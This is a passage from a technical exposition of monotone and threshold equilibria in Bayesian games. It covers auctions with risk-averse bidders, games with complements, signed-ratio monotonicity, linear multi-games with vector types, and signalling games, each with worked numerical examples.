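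$$\alpha = \frac{u'(-2)}{u'(2)} - 1,$$

which is zero for a risk-neutral bidder and grows with risk aversion. If the first value rises by $\Delta_1 \ge 0$ and the second by $\Delta_2$, the new type counts as higher when $\Delta_2 \ge \alpha\Delta_1$.

The important comparison is between winning two items and winning one. Since $u$ is steepest at −2 and flattest at 2, the rise in values adds at least $u'(2)(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$ to the utility of winning two and at most $u'(-2)\Delta_1$ to the utility of winning one. The first amount is at least as large as the second exactly when $\Delta_2 \ge \alpha\Delta_1$. So under this order the gain from bidding higher never falls as the type rises, and Reny's theorem gives a non-trivial equilibrium that is monotone in the order. Reny proved the same for discriminatory auctions, in which winners pay their own bids. Before this, nobody knew whether these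 auctions had pure equilibria when bidders were risk-averse and could bid any amount.

However, the order may rank few types. In the table above the surpluses run from 2 to 12, and the slope of the logarithm falls from 1/2 to 1/12 over that range, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 5. The first value rises by 6 from one bidder to the other, so the second would have to rise by at least 30 for the order to rank them, but it rises by only 0.2. The theorem therefore does not imply which of them bids more. Monotonicity restricts bids less when bidders are more risk-averse.

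Reny again used a specially chosen order, this time for a model in which firms compete on price and have private information about both their costs and their demand. Costs may well be affiliated, but news that is good for one firm's demand may be bad for another's. In the equilibrium he obtains, prices are monotone in costs but may depend on the demand information in any way.

### Starting from the top and from the bottom

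Reny's theorem, like Athey's, does not show how to find an equilibrium. In 2007 Timothy Van Zandt and Xavier Vives published a constructive theorem for games with complements. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, summarises its three conditions. First, a player's gain from a higher action must not fall when the others take higher actions, or when the player's own other actions are higher. Second, that gain must not fall when anyone's type rises. Third, a higher type must expect the others' types to be higher, in a sense weaker than affiliation.

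Such a game has a greatest and a least equilibrium, and both are monotone. One finds the greatest by starting with every player taking the highest action at every type and then repeatedly taking best replies, which can only lower the actions. The same process started from the lowest actions rises to the least equilibrium.

Vives illustrates this with a technology that is worth more when more people use it. Suppose the payoff from adopting is the share of a large population that adopts, minus a private cost. Costs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and any two people's costs have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.25. If everybody adopts, a person adopts at any cost below 1. The best reply to that has a cutoff of 0.946, and the next cutoffs are 0.920, 0.906, 0.897 and 0.892. They converge to 0.881, where 94% of people adopt. Starting from nobody adopting, the cutoffs are 0, 0.054,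 0.080, 0.094 and so on up to 0.119, where 6% adopt.

In this game the two ends meet, and the equilibrium is unique, if

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} < 1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the costs. The left side is 1.24 with a correlation of 0.25 and 0.60 with a correlation of 0.75. In the second case both sequences converge to a cutoff of 0.5. A wider spread of costs also lowers the left side, so one formula contains both routes to uniqueness from the earlier sections, types that differ a lot and types that are strongly correlated.

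The game may have other equilibria, including non-monotone ones, but they all lie between the greatest and the least. For example, the two friends go to the beach when it is cold or hot and stay at home otherwise. Their strategy lies between the greatest equilibrium, always going, and the least, never going.

Reny calls the Van Zandt and Vives theorem perhaps the strongest possible for games with complements, and regards his own as complementary to it because theirs does not cover many auctions. For example, in a first-price auction with independent private values, a bidder might raise their bid when a rival with a high value bids slightly more. If the rival bids much more, the bidder may do better to bid lower, winning less often but keeping a larger surplus when they win.

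### When averaging destroys single crossing

As the previous section noted, a modeller who checks single crossing for each action the others might take still has to check it for the average payoff difference, which can cross zero twice. The exception is when complements give increasing differences.

Suppose a player, whose type is low, middle or high, decides whether to act. The opponent plays one of two actions, each with probability 1/2 whatever the player's type.

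| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting against the first action | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Gain from acting against the second action | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Average gain | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Every type gains by acting against the opponent's first action, and only the high type gains against the second, so the best response to either action alone is a threshold strategy. If the opponent plays the first action with probability $q$, the average gains from acting for the low, middle and high types are $3q - 1$, $3q - 2$ and $3q + 1$. For every $q$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the low and high types act and the middle type does not, so the best response is not a threshold strategy.

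The ratio condition of Quah and Strulovici from the previous section identifies the trouble. They call it "signed-ratio monotonicity". For two single crossing functions $f$ and $g$, and any type $s'$ at which $g$ is negative and $f$ is positive, it requires that

$$-\frac{g(s')}{f(s')} \;\ge\; -\frac{g(s'')}{f(s'')} \quad\text{for every } s'' > s',$$

and that the same holds with the two functions swapped. In the example the ratio is 1/2 for the low type and 2 for the middle type, so the condition fails.

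Without the condition, single crossing fails when the weights make the gain and the loss cancel at $s'$. In the example, half of the first row plus the whole of the second gives 0, −1.5 and 3. The low type is indifferent and the middle type strictly prefers not to act, which violates single crossing. If the ratio had not risen, the weights that made the low type indifferent would have left the middle type willing to act.

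Here, reordering the types solves the problem. The two rows differ by 3 for every type, so each type's gain is a private term, plus 3 if the opponent plays the first action, as in the private-cost games. In the order middle, low, high, the rows become (1, 2, 4) and (−2, −1, 1). Both increase, and every average crosses zero at most once. When the opponent has three or more actions, there may be no order that works. Suppose one type gains 1, −1 and −2 against the opponent's three actions, and another gains 1, −2 and −1. An opponent who mixes the first two actions can make only the first type want to act, and one who mixes the first and third can make only the second type want to act, so neither order works.

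### Checking every pair, and the risk-averse bidder

Quah and Strulovici prove that if every pair among any number of single crossing functions obeys the condition, every average of the functions is single crossing. The proof splits the functions into parts and groups them, at most two at a time, so that each group has a nonnegative sum. For example, if three functions take the values 1, −2 and 3 at some type, the first plus half of the second is 0, the other half of the second plus a third of the third is 0, and two thirds of the third is left over. Each group's sum stays nonnegative at higher types, so the total does too. The condition has to be checked for every pair, because two functions can each obey it with a third and still violate it with each other.

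The condition explains the risk-averse bidder's behavior. For the bidder with values (6, 5.5), the gain in money from bidding for the second item is 1.5 when the rivals' second bid is 4, and −2.5 when it is 0. For the bidder with values (12, 5.7), these gains are 1.7 and −2.3, so the average is higher. In units of utility, the first bidder gains 0.560 or loses 0.539, and the second gains 0.193 or loses 0.213. The ratio of loss to gain rises from 0.96 to 1.10, and the average gain in utility changes from positive to negative.

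Quah and Strulovici find cases where risk aversion does no such harm. A fall in marginal cost still leads a monopolist who is uncertain about demand to produce more if the firm tolerates a given risk more easily as it gets richer, and if in states of high demand the price is higher and falls proportionally less as output rises. The firm's riskier choice is the higher output, which it is more willing to choose when richer. A bidder with logarithmic utility also tolerates risk better when richer, but the riskier choice in the auction is the lower bid.

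### Beliefs that change with the type

In the three-type example, the opponent's probabilities are the same for every type. When types are correlated, the weights in the average also change with the type. Statisticians had met this problem before Harsanyi's papers. In 1956 Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin studied a statistician who chooses between two actions after seeing a noisy measurement of an unknown state, and asked when a cutoff on the measurement is as good as any other rule. They assumed that the gain from the second action changes sign once, from negative to positive, as the state rises, and that the measurement and the state are, in today's terms, affiliated.

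Under these assumptions, the expected gain changes sign at most once as the measurement rises. Suppose the expected gain is zero at some measurement, and the gain changes from negative to positive at state $s_0$. Because of affiliation, a higher measurement multiplies the weight of each state by a factor that rises with the state. It therefore multiplies the weight of every loss by at most the factor at $s_0$, and the weight of every gain by at least that factor. Gains and losses balanced at the original measurement, so at the higher one the gains are at least as large as the losses.

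In Karlin and Rubin's problem the measurement affects only beliefs, while in a game a player's type usually affects the player's payoff too. Quah and Strulovici allow for both effects. With several opponents and affiliated types, they require the gain to be single crossing in all the types together and the ratio condition to hold for each opponent's type as well as the player's own. Reny and Zamir's three-bidder example violates the ratio condition on opponents' types. Bidder 1 loses from the higher bid when bidder 2's signal is low and gains when it is high, and the ratio of the loss to the gain increases from 1/2 to 4/3 as bidder 3's signal rises.

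### Why increasing differences are safer

Increasing differences avoid these calculations when the opponents' types are independent of the player's own. Let $D_j(t)$ be type $t$'s gain from the higher action when the others do $j$, and let $w_j$ be the probability of $j$. If no $D_j$ falls as the type rises from $t$ to $t'$, then

$$\sum_j w_j D_j(t') - \sum_j w_j D_j(t) = \sum_j w_j\,\bigl(D_j(t') - D_j(t)\bigr) \ge 0,$$

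because every term in the last sum is nonnegative. The average gain never falls, whatever the probabilities, so it crosses zero at most once. The rows of the three-type example fall from low to middle, and this is the only reason that the average can misbehave.

If a player's beliefs vary with its type, the argument still works in Athey's supermodular case but can fail outside it, as it did for the cafés whose costs moved in opposite directions.

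Increasing differences depend on the units of payoff. The risk-averse bidder's payoff has increasing differences in money but not after the logarithm is applied, even though the bidder ranks riskless outcomes the same way. Single crossing against each action of the rivals still holds after the logarithm is applied, but it can fail once payoffs are averaged over those actions. He, Sun and Xu also need increasing differences, not just single crossing, to guarantee monotone equilibria that survive small mistakes by the players.

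## Vector types and three or more unordered actions, 2012 to 2025

The existence theorems of Athey, McAdams and Reny all assume an order on types, so that higher types want higher actions. If payoffs are linear in a player's type, best replies have a simple shape even when neither the types nor the actions have a natural order. In the lamp game with a private value and a private cost, for example, a straight line separated the neighbours who paid from those who did not. Abbas Edalat, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and several co-authors have studied games with linear payoffs of this kind since 2012.

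### One action in several games

Edalat, Ghoroghi and Sakellariou (2012), in *Multi-games and a double game extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined two companies that invest in the same two countries. Each company divides its assets between the countries and plays a separate game against the other in each. Its total payoff is the average of its payoffs in the two games, weighted by the shares of its assets. If the shares are private, they are the company's type, and the combined game is Bayesian. Edalat and his co-authors call this a multi-game. It is uniform if each player must take the same action in every component game.

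When one decision affects several concerns, each component game can also represent one of them. For example, a company deciding whether to build a plant in a controversial area may care about its market share and its reputation, and only the company knows how much weight it puts on each.

In symbols, player $i$'s type is a list of weights $\theta_i = (\theta_{i1}, \dots, \theta_{im})$, none of them negative, and its payoff is

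$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \theta_{ij}\, u_{ij}(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the player's payoff in game $j$. Edalat, Ghorban and Ghoroghi, in *Ex Post Nash Equilibrium in Linear Bayesian Games for Decision Making*, show that every game in which payoffs are linear in the player's own list of numbers is equivalent to a uniform multi-game. For each entry of the type, the numbers that multiply it, one for each combination of actions, are the payoff table of a component game. Dividing a type by the sum of its entries multiplies all its payoffs by the same positive number, which changes none of its choices, so we can assume that the weights add up to 1.

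Dividing the type by the sum of its entries shortens it by one number. In the lamp game, a neighbour with value $v$ and cost $c$ paid when $c$ was below $2v/3$. After the division, the weight on the cost is $w = c/(v+c)$, and the same neighbour pays when $w$ is below 2/5, so the type is again one number with a cutoff. With three games, the possible weights fill a triangle.

### The sign of a dot product

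Let each player have two actions, 0 and 1, and let the players' types be independent, so that every type of player $i$ expects the same behaviour from the others. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the player's expected gain from action 1 over action 0 in game $j$, given the others' strategies. The payoff difference is

$$D_i(\theta_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \theta_{ij}\,\delta_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \delta_i,$$

the dot product of the player's weights and the list of gains. The player takes action 1 where it is positive and action 0 where it is negative. The indifferent types lie on a flat boundary, which is a point if there are two games, a line if there are three and a plane if there are four. Huot and Edalat (2023), in *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibrium for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types*, call the list $\delta_i$ the player's threshold and extend the term "threshold strategy" to any strategy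 that follows the sign of the dot product. The derivation assumes nothing about the others' strategies, so unless $\delta_i$ is zero in every entry, every best reply has this form.

Suppose that a company cares about market share, reputation and local jobs. Given what it expects of its rival, leaving the site alone gains it 4 in reputation and loses it 3 in market share and 1 in jobs. The company leaves the site alone if

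$$4\theta_R > 3\theta_M + \theta_J.$$

A company that puts no weight on jobs needs a weight on reputation above 3/7, and one that puts no weight on market share needs a weight on reputation above 1/5. The boundary is the straight line between these two points on the edges of the triangle. If the rival's behaviour changes so that the loss in market share is 4, the first point moves from 3/7 to 1/2 and the second stays at 1/5, so the line tilts.

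### Market share against reputation

Huot and Edalat work out a version with two companies and two concerns. The payoffs to one company are:

| | Rival leaves the site alone | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Market share if the company leaves the site alone | 5 | 0 |
| Market share if it builds | 9 | 2 |
| Reputation if it leaves the site alone | 4 | 4 |
| Reputation if it builds | 0 | 0 |

On market share alone, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because building always pays more but both companies do better if neither builds. Let $\theta$ be the weight on reputation, $1-\theta$ the weight on market share and $x$ the probability that the rival leaves the site alone. Building gains $4x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 2x$ in market share and loses 4 in reputation, so the company leaves the site alone if $4\theta > (1-\theta)(2+2x)$, or

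$$\theta > \frac{1+x}{3+x}.$$

The cutoff is 1/3 against a rival that is sure to build and 1/2 against one that is sure not to. Both cutoffs therefore lie between 1/3 and 1/2 in any equilibrium, whatever the distribution of the weights. If the weights are uniform between 0 and 1, a rival with cutoff $k$ leaves the site alone with probability $1-k$. A common cutoff must then satisfy $k = (2-k)/(4-k)$, or $k^2 - 5k + 2 = 0$. The solution below 1 is $(5-\sqrt{17})/2$, about 0.438. Each company builds with probability 44%, and both build with probability 19%.

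Edalat and his co-authors introduced games of this kind in 2012 as the "double game" for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A double game pairs the dilemma with a "social game" that gives the same reward for cooperating whatever the other player does. Huot and Edalat show that with uniform weights such a game always has exactly one pure equilibrium, in which both players use the same cutoff.

In the example, companies with weights below 1/3 build regardless of what the rival does, and companies with weights above 1/2 never build. If no weight lies strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, these choices are an equilibrium for every distribution of the weights, so the players need not know the distribution. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (Edalat and Hossein Ghorban, 2018) proves that strategies are an equilibrium for every distribution exactly when, for each combination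 of types, the actions they prescribe would be a Nash equilibrium if the players knew each other's types. A company with a weight of 5/12 would break this condition. It wants to build only if the rival does not, so its best choice depends on how likely each kind of rival is. For two players with finitely many types, Edalat's 2012 paper gives a test for this condition that runs in time proportional to the number of types.

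Edalat and Hossein Ghorban also mistakenly propose an equilibrium of the double game in which a player who puts weight $\theta$ on the social game cooperates with probability $\theta$. For example, a company that puts weight 0.25 on reputation and faces a rival who builds gets 1.5 from building and 1 from leaving the site alone. If it leaves the site alone a quarter of the time, it gets 1.375, so it would do better to always build.

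### When a pure equilibrium exists

Huot and Edalat's main theorem is that a two-action game with any number of players and component games has a pure equilibrium if types are independent and have a density, and each player has at least one component game in which one action is strictly better whatever the others do. For the companies, reputation is such a component game.

The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium. Each player's $\delta_i$ has at least one nonzero entry because of the game in which one action is strictly better. The indifferent types therefore lie on a flat boundary, which has probability zero. Only these types can randomise, so having each of them pick one action instead does not change the probabilities the other players face.

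Milgrom and Weber's 1985 theorem already guarantees a pure equilibrium for independent atomless types and finitely many actions, without the assumption about a strictly better action. With that assumption, every equilibrium must also have a flat boundary, and almost every type must strictly prefer its action.

The theorem also applies to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each either swerves or drives on. Huot and Edalat split the drivers' motives into ego and survival. For ego, driving on is worth 1 more than swerving whatever the other driver does. For survival, it is worth 2 less than swerving if the other drives on, and the same if the other swerves. A driver with weight $\theta$ on survival drives on if $1-\theta$ exceeds $2\theta c$, where $c$ is the probability that the other drives on, so the cutoff is $1/(1+2c)$. With uniform weights, $c$ must equal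 this cutoff, which gives $c = 1/2$, and the drivers crash a quarter of the time.

### When the preferred side flips

In the games so far, each player's types on one particular side of the cutoff take action 1, whatever the opponent does. This can change if no concern has a strictly better action. Suppose two strangers each decide whether to sit in a small park. For a person who wants company, going is worth 1 if the other goes and −1 if not. For a person who wants quiet, going is worth −1 if the other goes and 1 if not. Each stranger puts weight $\theta$ on quiet and $1-\theta$ on company. If the other goes with probability $x$, the payoff difference between going and staying at home is

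$$D(\theta) = (1-\theta)(2x-1) + \theta(1-2x) = (1-2\theta)(2x-1).$$

Strangers with $\theta$ below 1/2 go if $x$ is above 1/2, and those with $\theta$ above 1/2 go if $x$ is below 1/2. At $x = 1/2$ every type is indifferent. Huot and Edalat use the term "forbidden value" for the opponent's probability at which the preferred side flips, because no formula for the cutoff applies there.

Neither order on the types satisfies Athey's single crossing condition, because whether low or high types prefer to go depends on how often the opponent goes. Yet the best reply has a single cutoff whenever the opponent's probability of going, $x$, is not 1/2. If the types are uniform, the game has equilibria in which one player does not use a cutoff strategy. Suppose player 1 goes when $\theta$ is below 1/2, and player 2 goes when $\theta$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Player 2 goes with probability 0.8, so player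 1's rule is a best reply. Player 1 goes with probability 1/2, so every type of player 2 is indifferent and player 2's rule is also a best reply.

### Finitely many types

A continuous type distribution matters more here than it did for the cutoffs. If each player has finitely many types, a single type can have positive probability, and every equilibrium may require such a type to randomise.

Huot and Edalat prove that the double game for the Prisoner's Dilemma still has a pure equilibrium when it has finitely many types. When one player's cutoff rises, the payoffs determine whether the other's best cutoff rises or falls, and the direction is the same for both players. After two rounds of replies, a higher initial cutoff therefore leads to a cutoff at least as high as a lower initial cutoff does. If the replies start from the lowest cutoff, the cutoff reached every two rounds never falls,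 and it must stop at an equilibrium because there are finitely many distinguishable cutoffs.

Other double games can cycle. In an example from *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibria for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types*, the published version of Huot and Edalat's paper, the gains from taking action 1 instead of action 0 are:

| | Opponent takes action 1 | Opponent takes action 0 |
|---|---|---|
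| Player 1, game 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Player 1, game 2 | −5 | 1 |
| Player 2, game 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Player 2, game 2 | −1 | 0 |

A type is the weight on game 2. Player 1's weight is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.6, and player 2's is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8. Each player's types have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, in that order.

If player 2 always takes action 0, every type of player 1 prefers action 1. If player 1 always takes action 1, player 2's types below 0.5 take action 1, so player 2 takes it with probability 0.7. Every type of player 1 then prefers action 0, and if player 1 always takes action 0, so does player 2. This completes a cycle of best replies, and every other starting point leads into it, so no pure equilibrium exists. This happens because player 1 takes action 1 less often when player 2 takes it more often, whereas player 2 wants to take action 1 when player 1 does.

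In the mixed equilibrium, player 1's type 0.6 takes action 1 with probability 1/6, and player 2's type 0.4 takes it with probability 3/56. If we spread each type's probability evenly over a short interval, a cutoff inside the interval can replace the randomising. Raising player 1's highest weight from 0.6 to 0.7 also restores a pure equilibrium, in which player 1 takes action 1 when their weight is 0.2 or 0.5, and player 2 only when their weight is 0.2.

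So the same payoffs can allow a pure equilibrium for some sets of types but not for others. Huot and Edalat tested hundreds of random payoff tables, each with many sets of types. Every table had a pure equilibrium for at least one set, and they conjecture that this holds for all payoff tables.

The conjecture is true. To prove it, we fix a weight strictly between 0 and 1 for each player and suppose that each player knows the other's weight. If the resulting game has a pure equilibrium, the conjecture holds, because one type per player counts as a set of types. Otherwise, the game has a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 takes action 1 with some probability $y$. Player 1's payoff difference is zero at the chosen weight and linear in the weight, so types just to one side are willing to take action 1 and types just to the other side are willing to take action 0. We replace the single type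 with one on each side, and give the type that is willing to take action 1 probability $y$. We do the same for player 2. Both players then face the same odds as before, and each type plays a pure action.

### Three lines

With more than two actions, Huot and Edalat suggest that each type should take the action with the highest of the linear payoffs, but they leave the analysis to future work. With two component games, one can draw each action's expected payoff as a straight line over the weight $t$ on game 2, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that, given the opponents' strategies, the payoffs from actions A, B and C are

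$$1, \qquad 0.5 + t, \qquad 3t - 1.$$

A and B give the same payoff at $t = 0.5$, and B and C give the same payoff at $t = 0.75$. Types below 0.5 choose A, types between 0.5 and 0.75 choose B, and types above 0.75 choose C. The payoff lines for A and C cross at 2/3, where B gives a higher payoff than either.

If the payoff from B falls to $0.2 + t$, B equals A at $t = 0.8$ and C at $t = 0.6$, so B overtakes A only after C has overtaken B. At $t = 2/3$, where A and C both pay 1, B pays only 0.87, and at every other type A or C also pays more than B. No type chooses B, and a single cutoff at 2/3 separates A from C. This happens whenever the constant in B's payoff is below 1/3.

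In a game, the opponent's behaviour can change an action's payoff and so move the cutoffs. Let two players have independent uniform types, and let B give a payoff of $0.2 + t$, plus 1 if the other player also chooses B. If the other player chooses B with probability $q$, the cutoff between A and B is $0.8 - q$ and the cutoff between B and C is $0.6 + q/2$, provided that they fall in this order and between 0 and 1. The share of types that choose B is then $1.5q - 0.2$. It equals $q$ when $q = 0.4$, which gives an equilibrium with cutoffs at 0.4 and 0.8. There are two other symmetric equilibria, one in which nobody chooses B and the only cutoff is at 2/3, and one in which everybody chooses B and there is no cutoff. A search that assumes two cutoffs between 0 and 1 would miss both.

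### Convex regions

With three or more component games, the crossing points become flat boundaries and the intervals become regions. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban describe two firms that sell in three markets. Design costs force each firm to make the same product for all of them, and product 1 is always the best for market 1, product 2 for market 2 and product 3 for market 3. If the rival makes product 1, a firm's payoffs are:

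| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Product 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Product 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Let the firm's weights on the markets be $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Product 1 is better than product 2 when $w_1 + w_3 > 6w_2$, or equivalently when $w_2 < 1/7$. Product 1 is better than product 3 when $2w_1 > w_3$, and product 2 is better than product 3 when $w_1 + 6w_2 > 2w_3$. These comparisons divide the triangle of weights into three regions, one for each product, that meet at (2/7, 1/7, 4/7). A firm with equal weights makes product 2. If the rival makes product 3 instead, the regions meet at (3/11, 2/11, 6/11), and the boundary between products 1 and 2 no longer depends on $w_2$ alone.

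Each region is convex, because a type on the straight line between two others has payoffs that are weighted averages of theirs. If product 2 gives both of those types a higher payoff than the other products do, it also does so for every type between them.

Because the regions have no natural order, Athey's proof, which averages the jump points of monotone strategies, no longer applies. With two component games, the actions are ordered along the range of weights by how much better each one does in game 2 than in game 1. But this order depends on how the other players behave, so it can be A, B, C against one opponent strategy and C, A, B against another. Averaging the jump points of two such strategies need not produce a best reply, or even a strategy of the same shape.

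When types are independent, a player's strategy affects the other players only through the probability of each action. Because these probabilities sum to one, a single number per player is enough with two actions, however many component games there are, but three actions require two numbers.

Pure equilibria still exist when types are independent and atomless, by Milgrom and Weber's theorem. Huot and Edalat's argument also extends if, for each pair of a player's actions, some component game ranks the two in the same strict order whatever the other players do. The types indifferent between any two actions then lie on a flat boundary with probability zero. Every equilibrium is therefore pure, up to such ties, and divides the types into convex regions. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban's payoffs for the three markets meet this ranking condition for both firms.

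### Why payoffs need to be linear

Kartik and Kleiner (2024), in *Convex Choice*, study payoffs for which, given any menu of actions, the types that strictly prefer a given action form a convex set. They call this property convex choice and show that it is nearly equivalent to requiring that, for each pair of actions, a flat boundary separates the types that prefer one from the types that prefer the other. The direction of the boundary can differ from pair to pair. Monotonicity is a different requirement, under which the boundary can be curved but must respect the order on types.

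Many nonlinear payoffs satisfy this condition. Suppose a person's type is their location on a map, each action is a place, and people prefer closer places. The boundary between two places is the line of points equally far from both, whether the payoff falls with distance, its square or its square root.

As with single crossing, the difficulty comes from averaging, because each action is a lottery over the opponent's actions. Suppose a player's type is a pair of numbers $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. Acting yields $(2\theta_1)^2$ if the opponent goes left and $(2\theta_2)^2$ if the opponent goes right. Not acting yields $(1.1(\theta_1 + \theta_2))^2$.

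| Type | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, opponent goes left | 36 | 16 | 4 |
| Acting, opponent goes right | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| Acting, each equally likely | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Not acting | 19.36 | 19.36 | 19.36 |

If the opponent is certain to go left, or certain to go right, a straight line separates the types that act from those that do not. If the opponent is equally likely to do either, types (3, 1) and (1, 3) act but their midpoint, (2, 2), does not, so the set of types that act is not convex. Taking the square root of every payoff would make the payoffs linear without changing any type's choice against a predictable opponent. The regions would then be convex against the unpredictable opponent too.

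Kartik and Kleiner prove that, under some regularity conditions, convex choice over lotteries leaves only two possibilities. Either the type matters only through one weighted sum of its entries, so that it is really a single number, or one can write the payoffs as

$$v(a)\cdot\theta + w(a),$$

where $v(a)$ is a list of numbers and $w(a)$ a single number, both fixed by the action. This is a multi-game in which one more component game, with payoff $w(a)$, always has a weight of 1. In the example of places on a map, only the squared distance passes this test, apart from versions that stretch the map.

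The result explains why linear payoffs are so common in models with many-dimensional types, but it applies only when, for any two options, some third option is worth exactly their weighted average to every type. When the player has two actions and the opponent has only a few, nonlinear payoffs can also give convex regions.

### Searching for equilibria

Convex regions are most helpful for computing equilibria. Huot and Edalat solve a double game in which each player's weight on the social game is equally likely to be any of 61 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/60. If the other player cooperates with probability $x$, the best cutoff is $(x+3)/(x+15)$, which lies between 1/5 and 1/4. Cutoffs in that range allow only three sets of cooperating types, which give best cutoffs of about 0.240, 0.239 and 0.238. All three are between 14/60 and 15/60, so in equilibrium both players cooperate when their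 weight is at least 15/60.

In general, their algorithm tries each cutoff of player 1, computes player 2's best reply and then player 1's best reply to that, and stops if this last reply is the starting cutoff. The running time is proportional to the number of player 1's types and hardly depends on the number of player 2's types. For double games without the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithm also has to try both sides of each cutoff, because the preferred side can change.

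The number of strategies to try rises quickly with the number of actions. With 61 types on a line, a player could use:

| Actions | Strategies if the actions have a fixed order | Strategies if the order can vary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 122 |
| 3 | 1,953 | 10,983 |
| 4 | 41,664 | 864,484 |

The middle column counts the monotone strategies, and the last column counts every way of cutting the line into intervals and giving each a different action. These numbers are still tiny compared with the roughly $10^{29}$ pure strategies for three actions. Adding component games has a similar effect. If the 61 types are points in a triangle instead of on a line, and no three of them are on the same line, straight lines can divide them between two actions in 3,662 ways.

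With continuous types, one can search over action probabilities instead of strategies. The other players' action probabilities determine each type's best action, and the distribution of types then determines the player's own action probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that this calculation reproduces, so with $n$ players and three actions each, the probabilities must satisfy $2n$ equations, regardless of the number of component games.

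In 2013 Rabinovich, Naroditskiy, Gerding and Jennings published an algorithm for finding pure equilibria in games with finitely many actions and continuous independent types, where a player's payoff depends on its own type and on all players' actions. The algorithm adapts fictitious play, in which players repeatedly choose a best reply to the frequencies of the others' past actions. If the frequencies converge, a pure equilibrium with the limiting frequencies exists, and the algorithm can construct it when payoffs are linear in a player's type.

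Repeated best replies may not converge, and they can miss some equilibria. In the example with a bonus for matching on B, the best reply to a probability $q$ of B is to play B with probability $1.5q - 0.2$, as long as this is between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.3, successive replies are 0.25, 0.175, 0.0625 and 0. Starting from 0.5, they are 0.55, 0.625, 0.7375, 0.906 and 1. The only symmetric equilibrium in which all three actions occur is at 0.4, and replies that start on either side move away from it.

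## Signalling games and small mistakes, 2020 to 2026

Athey's theorem and its successors guarantee at least one monotone equilibrium, but there may also be non-monotone equilibria. Applied work often excludes these by assumption. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026), which models bidders communicating with a seller before an auction, considers only pure monotone strategies. Its appendix gives examples in which, without this restriction, some equilibria use non-monotone mixed strategies. The outcomes of these equilibria need not match those of any threshold equilibrium.

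Economists who estimate a model from data usually do not know which equilibrium the players were in, so a property that holds in every equilibrium is more useful to them than one that holds in only some. Such properties are harder to establish when one player moves first and another responds.

### The coder and the manager

In a signalling game, a sender who knows her type chooses an action. A receiver sees the action but not the type, updates his beliefs about the type, and chooses a reply. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, a worker chooses how much education to get, and education costs talented workers less. So for any given reply, the gain from more education rises with talent. This is the Spence–Mirrlees condition, a form of increasing differences.

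Liu and Pei (2020), in *Monotone equilibria in signaling games*, show that the condition does not make every equilibrium monotone. In their example, a student knows whether she prefers coding or managing and takes either an MS in statistics or an MBA. An employer sees the degree and hires her as a data analyst or as an account manager. The student and the employer always get the same payoff:

| | Analyst job | Account manager job |
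|---|---|---|
| Coder with an MS | 4 | 2 |
| Coder with an MBA | 3 | 1 |
| Manager with an MS | 1 | 3 |
| Manager with an MBA | 2 | 4 |

The payoffs are supermodular when the coder type is ranked above the manager type, the MS above the MBA, and the analyst job above the other job. Taking the MS instead of the MBA raises the coder's payoff by 1 and lowers the manager's by 1, whichever job follows. Getting the analyst job instead of the other raises the coder's payoff by 2 and lowers the manager's by 2. In the obvious equilibrium, coders take the MS, managers take the MBA, each gets the job she prefers, and everybody receives 4.

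There is also a reversed equilibrium, in which coders take the MBA, managers take the MS, and the employer hires MBA graduates as analysts and MS graduates as account managers. A coder gets 3, and would get 2 as an account manager if she switched to the MS. A manager also gets 3, and would get 2 with an MBA. The employer knows that an MBA graduate is a coder, so he gets 3 by hiring her as an analyst and 1 otherwise.

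Most tests for discarding implausible equilibria of signalling games restrict what the receiver may believe after an action that nobody was expected to take. Here some students choose each degree, so those tests do not apply. Everybody would also lose by deviating, so small changes in the payoffs do not remove the equilibrium.

The Spence–Mirrlees condition compares the two degrees with the job held fixed, but in this game the job depends on the degree. When the employer uses the reversed strategy, the student chooses between an MBA with the analyst job and an MS with the account manager job. The payoff from the MS minus the payoff from the MBA is then 1 for the manager type and −1 for the coder type, so it falls as the type rises.

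This cannot happen in Spence's model. Every type values a rise in the wage equally, and extra education costs higher types less, so the net gain from more education increases with type. Every equilibrium is therefore monotone, as with the private costs of earlier sections. An equilibrium can fail to be monotone only when types differ in how much they value the receiver's reply.

### When the receiver has two actions

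Liu and Pei's remedy is a condition on the sender's payoff that they call monotone-supermodularity. Every type must prefer to send a lower signal, because signals are costly, and must prefer a higher reply from the receiver. As the type rises, the cost of a higher signal must fall, and the value of a higher reply must not fall. The student's payoffs violate the first requirement, because coders like the MS and managers dislike the analyst job. Their first theorem is that every equilibrium is monotone if the sender's payoff meets this condition and the receiver has two actions.

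For example, suppose an employer offers either a good job or a bad one. The good job is worth 2 more than the bad one to every worker, and a degree costs talented workers 1 and other workers 1.5. If graduates get the good job with probability $p$ and non-graduates with probability $q$, the net gain from a degree is $2(p-q) - 1$ for a talented worker and $2(p-q) - 1.5$ for another worker. So whenever other workers are willing to get a degree, talented workers strictly prefer to get one.

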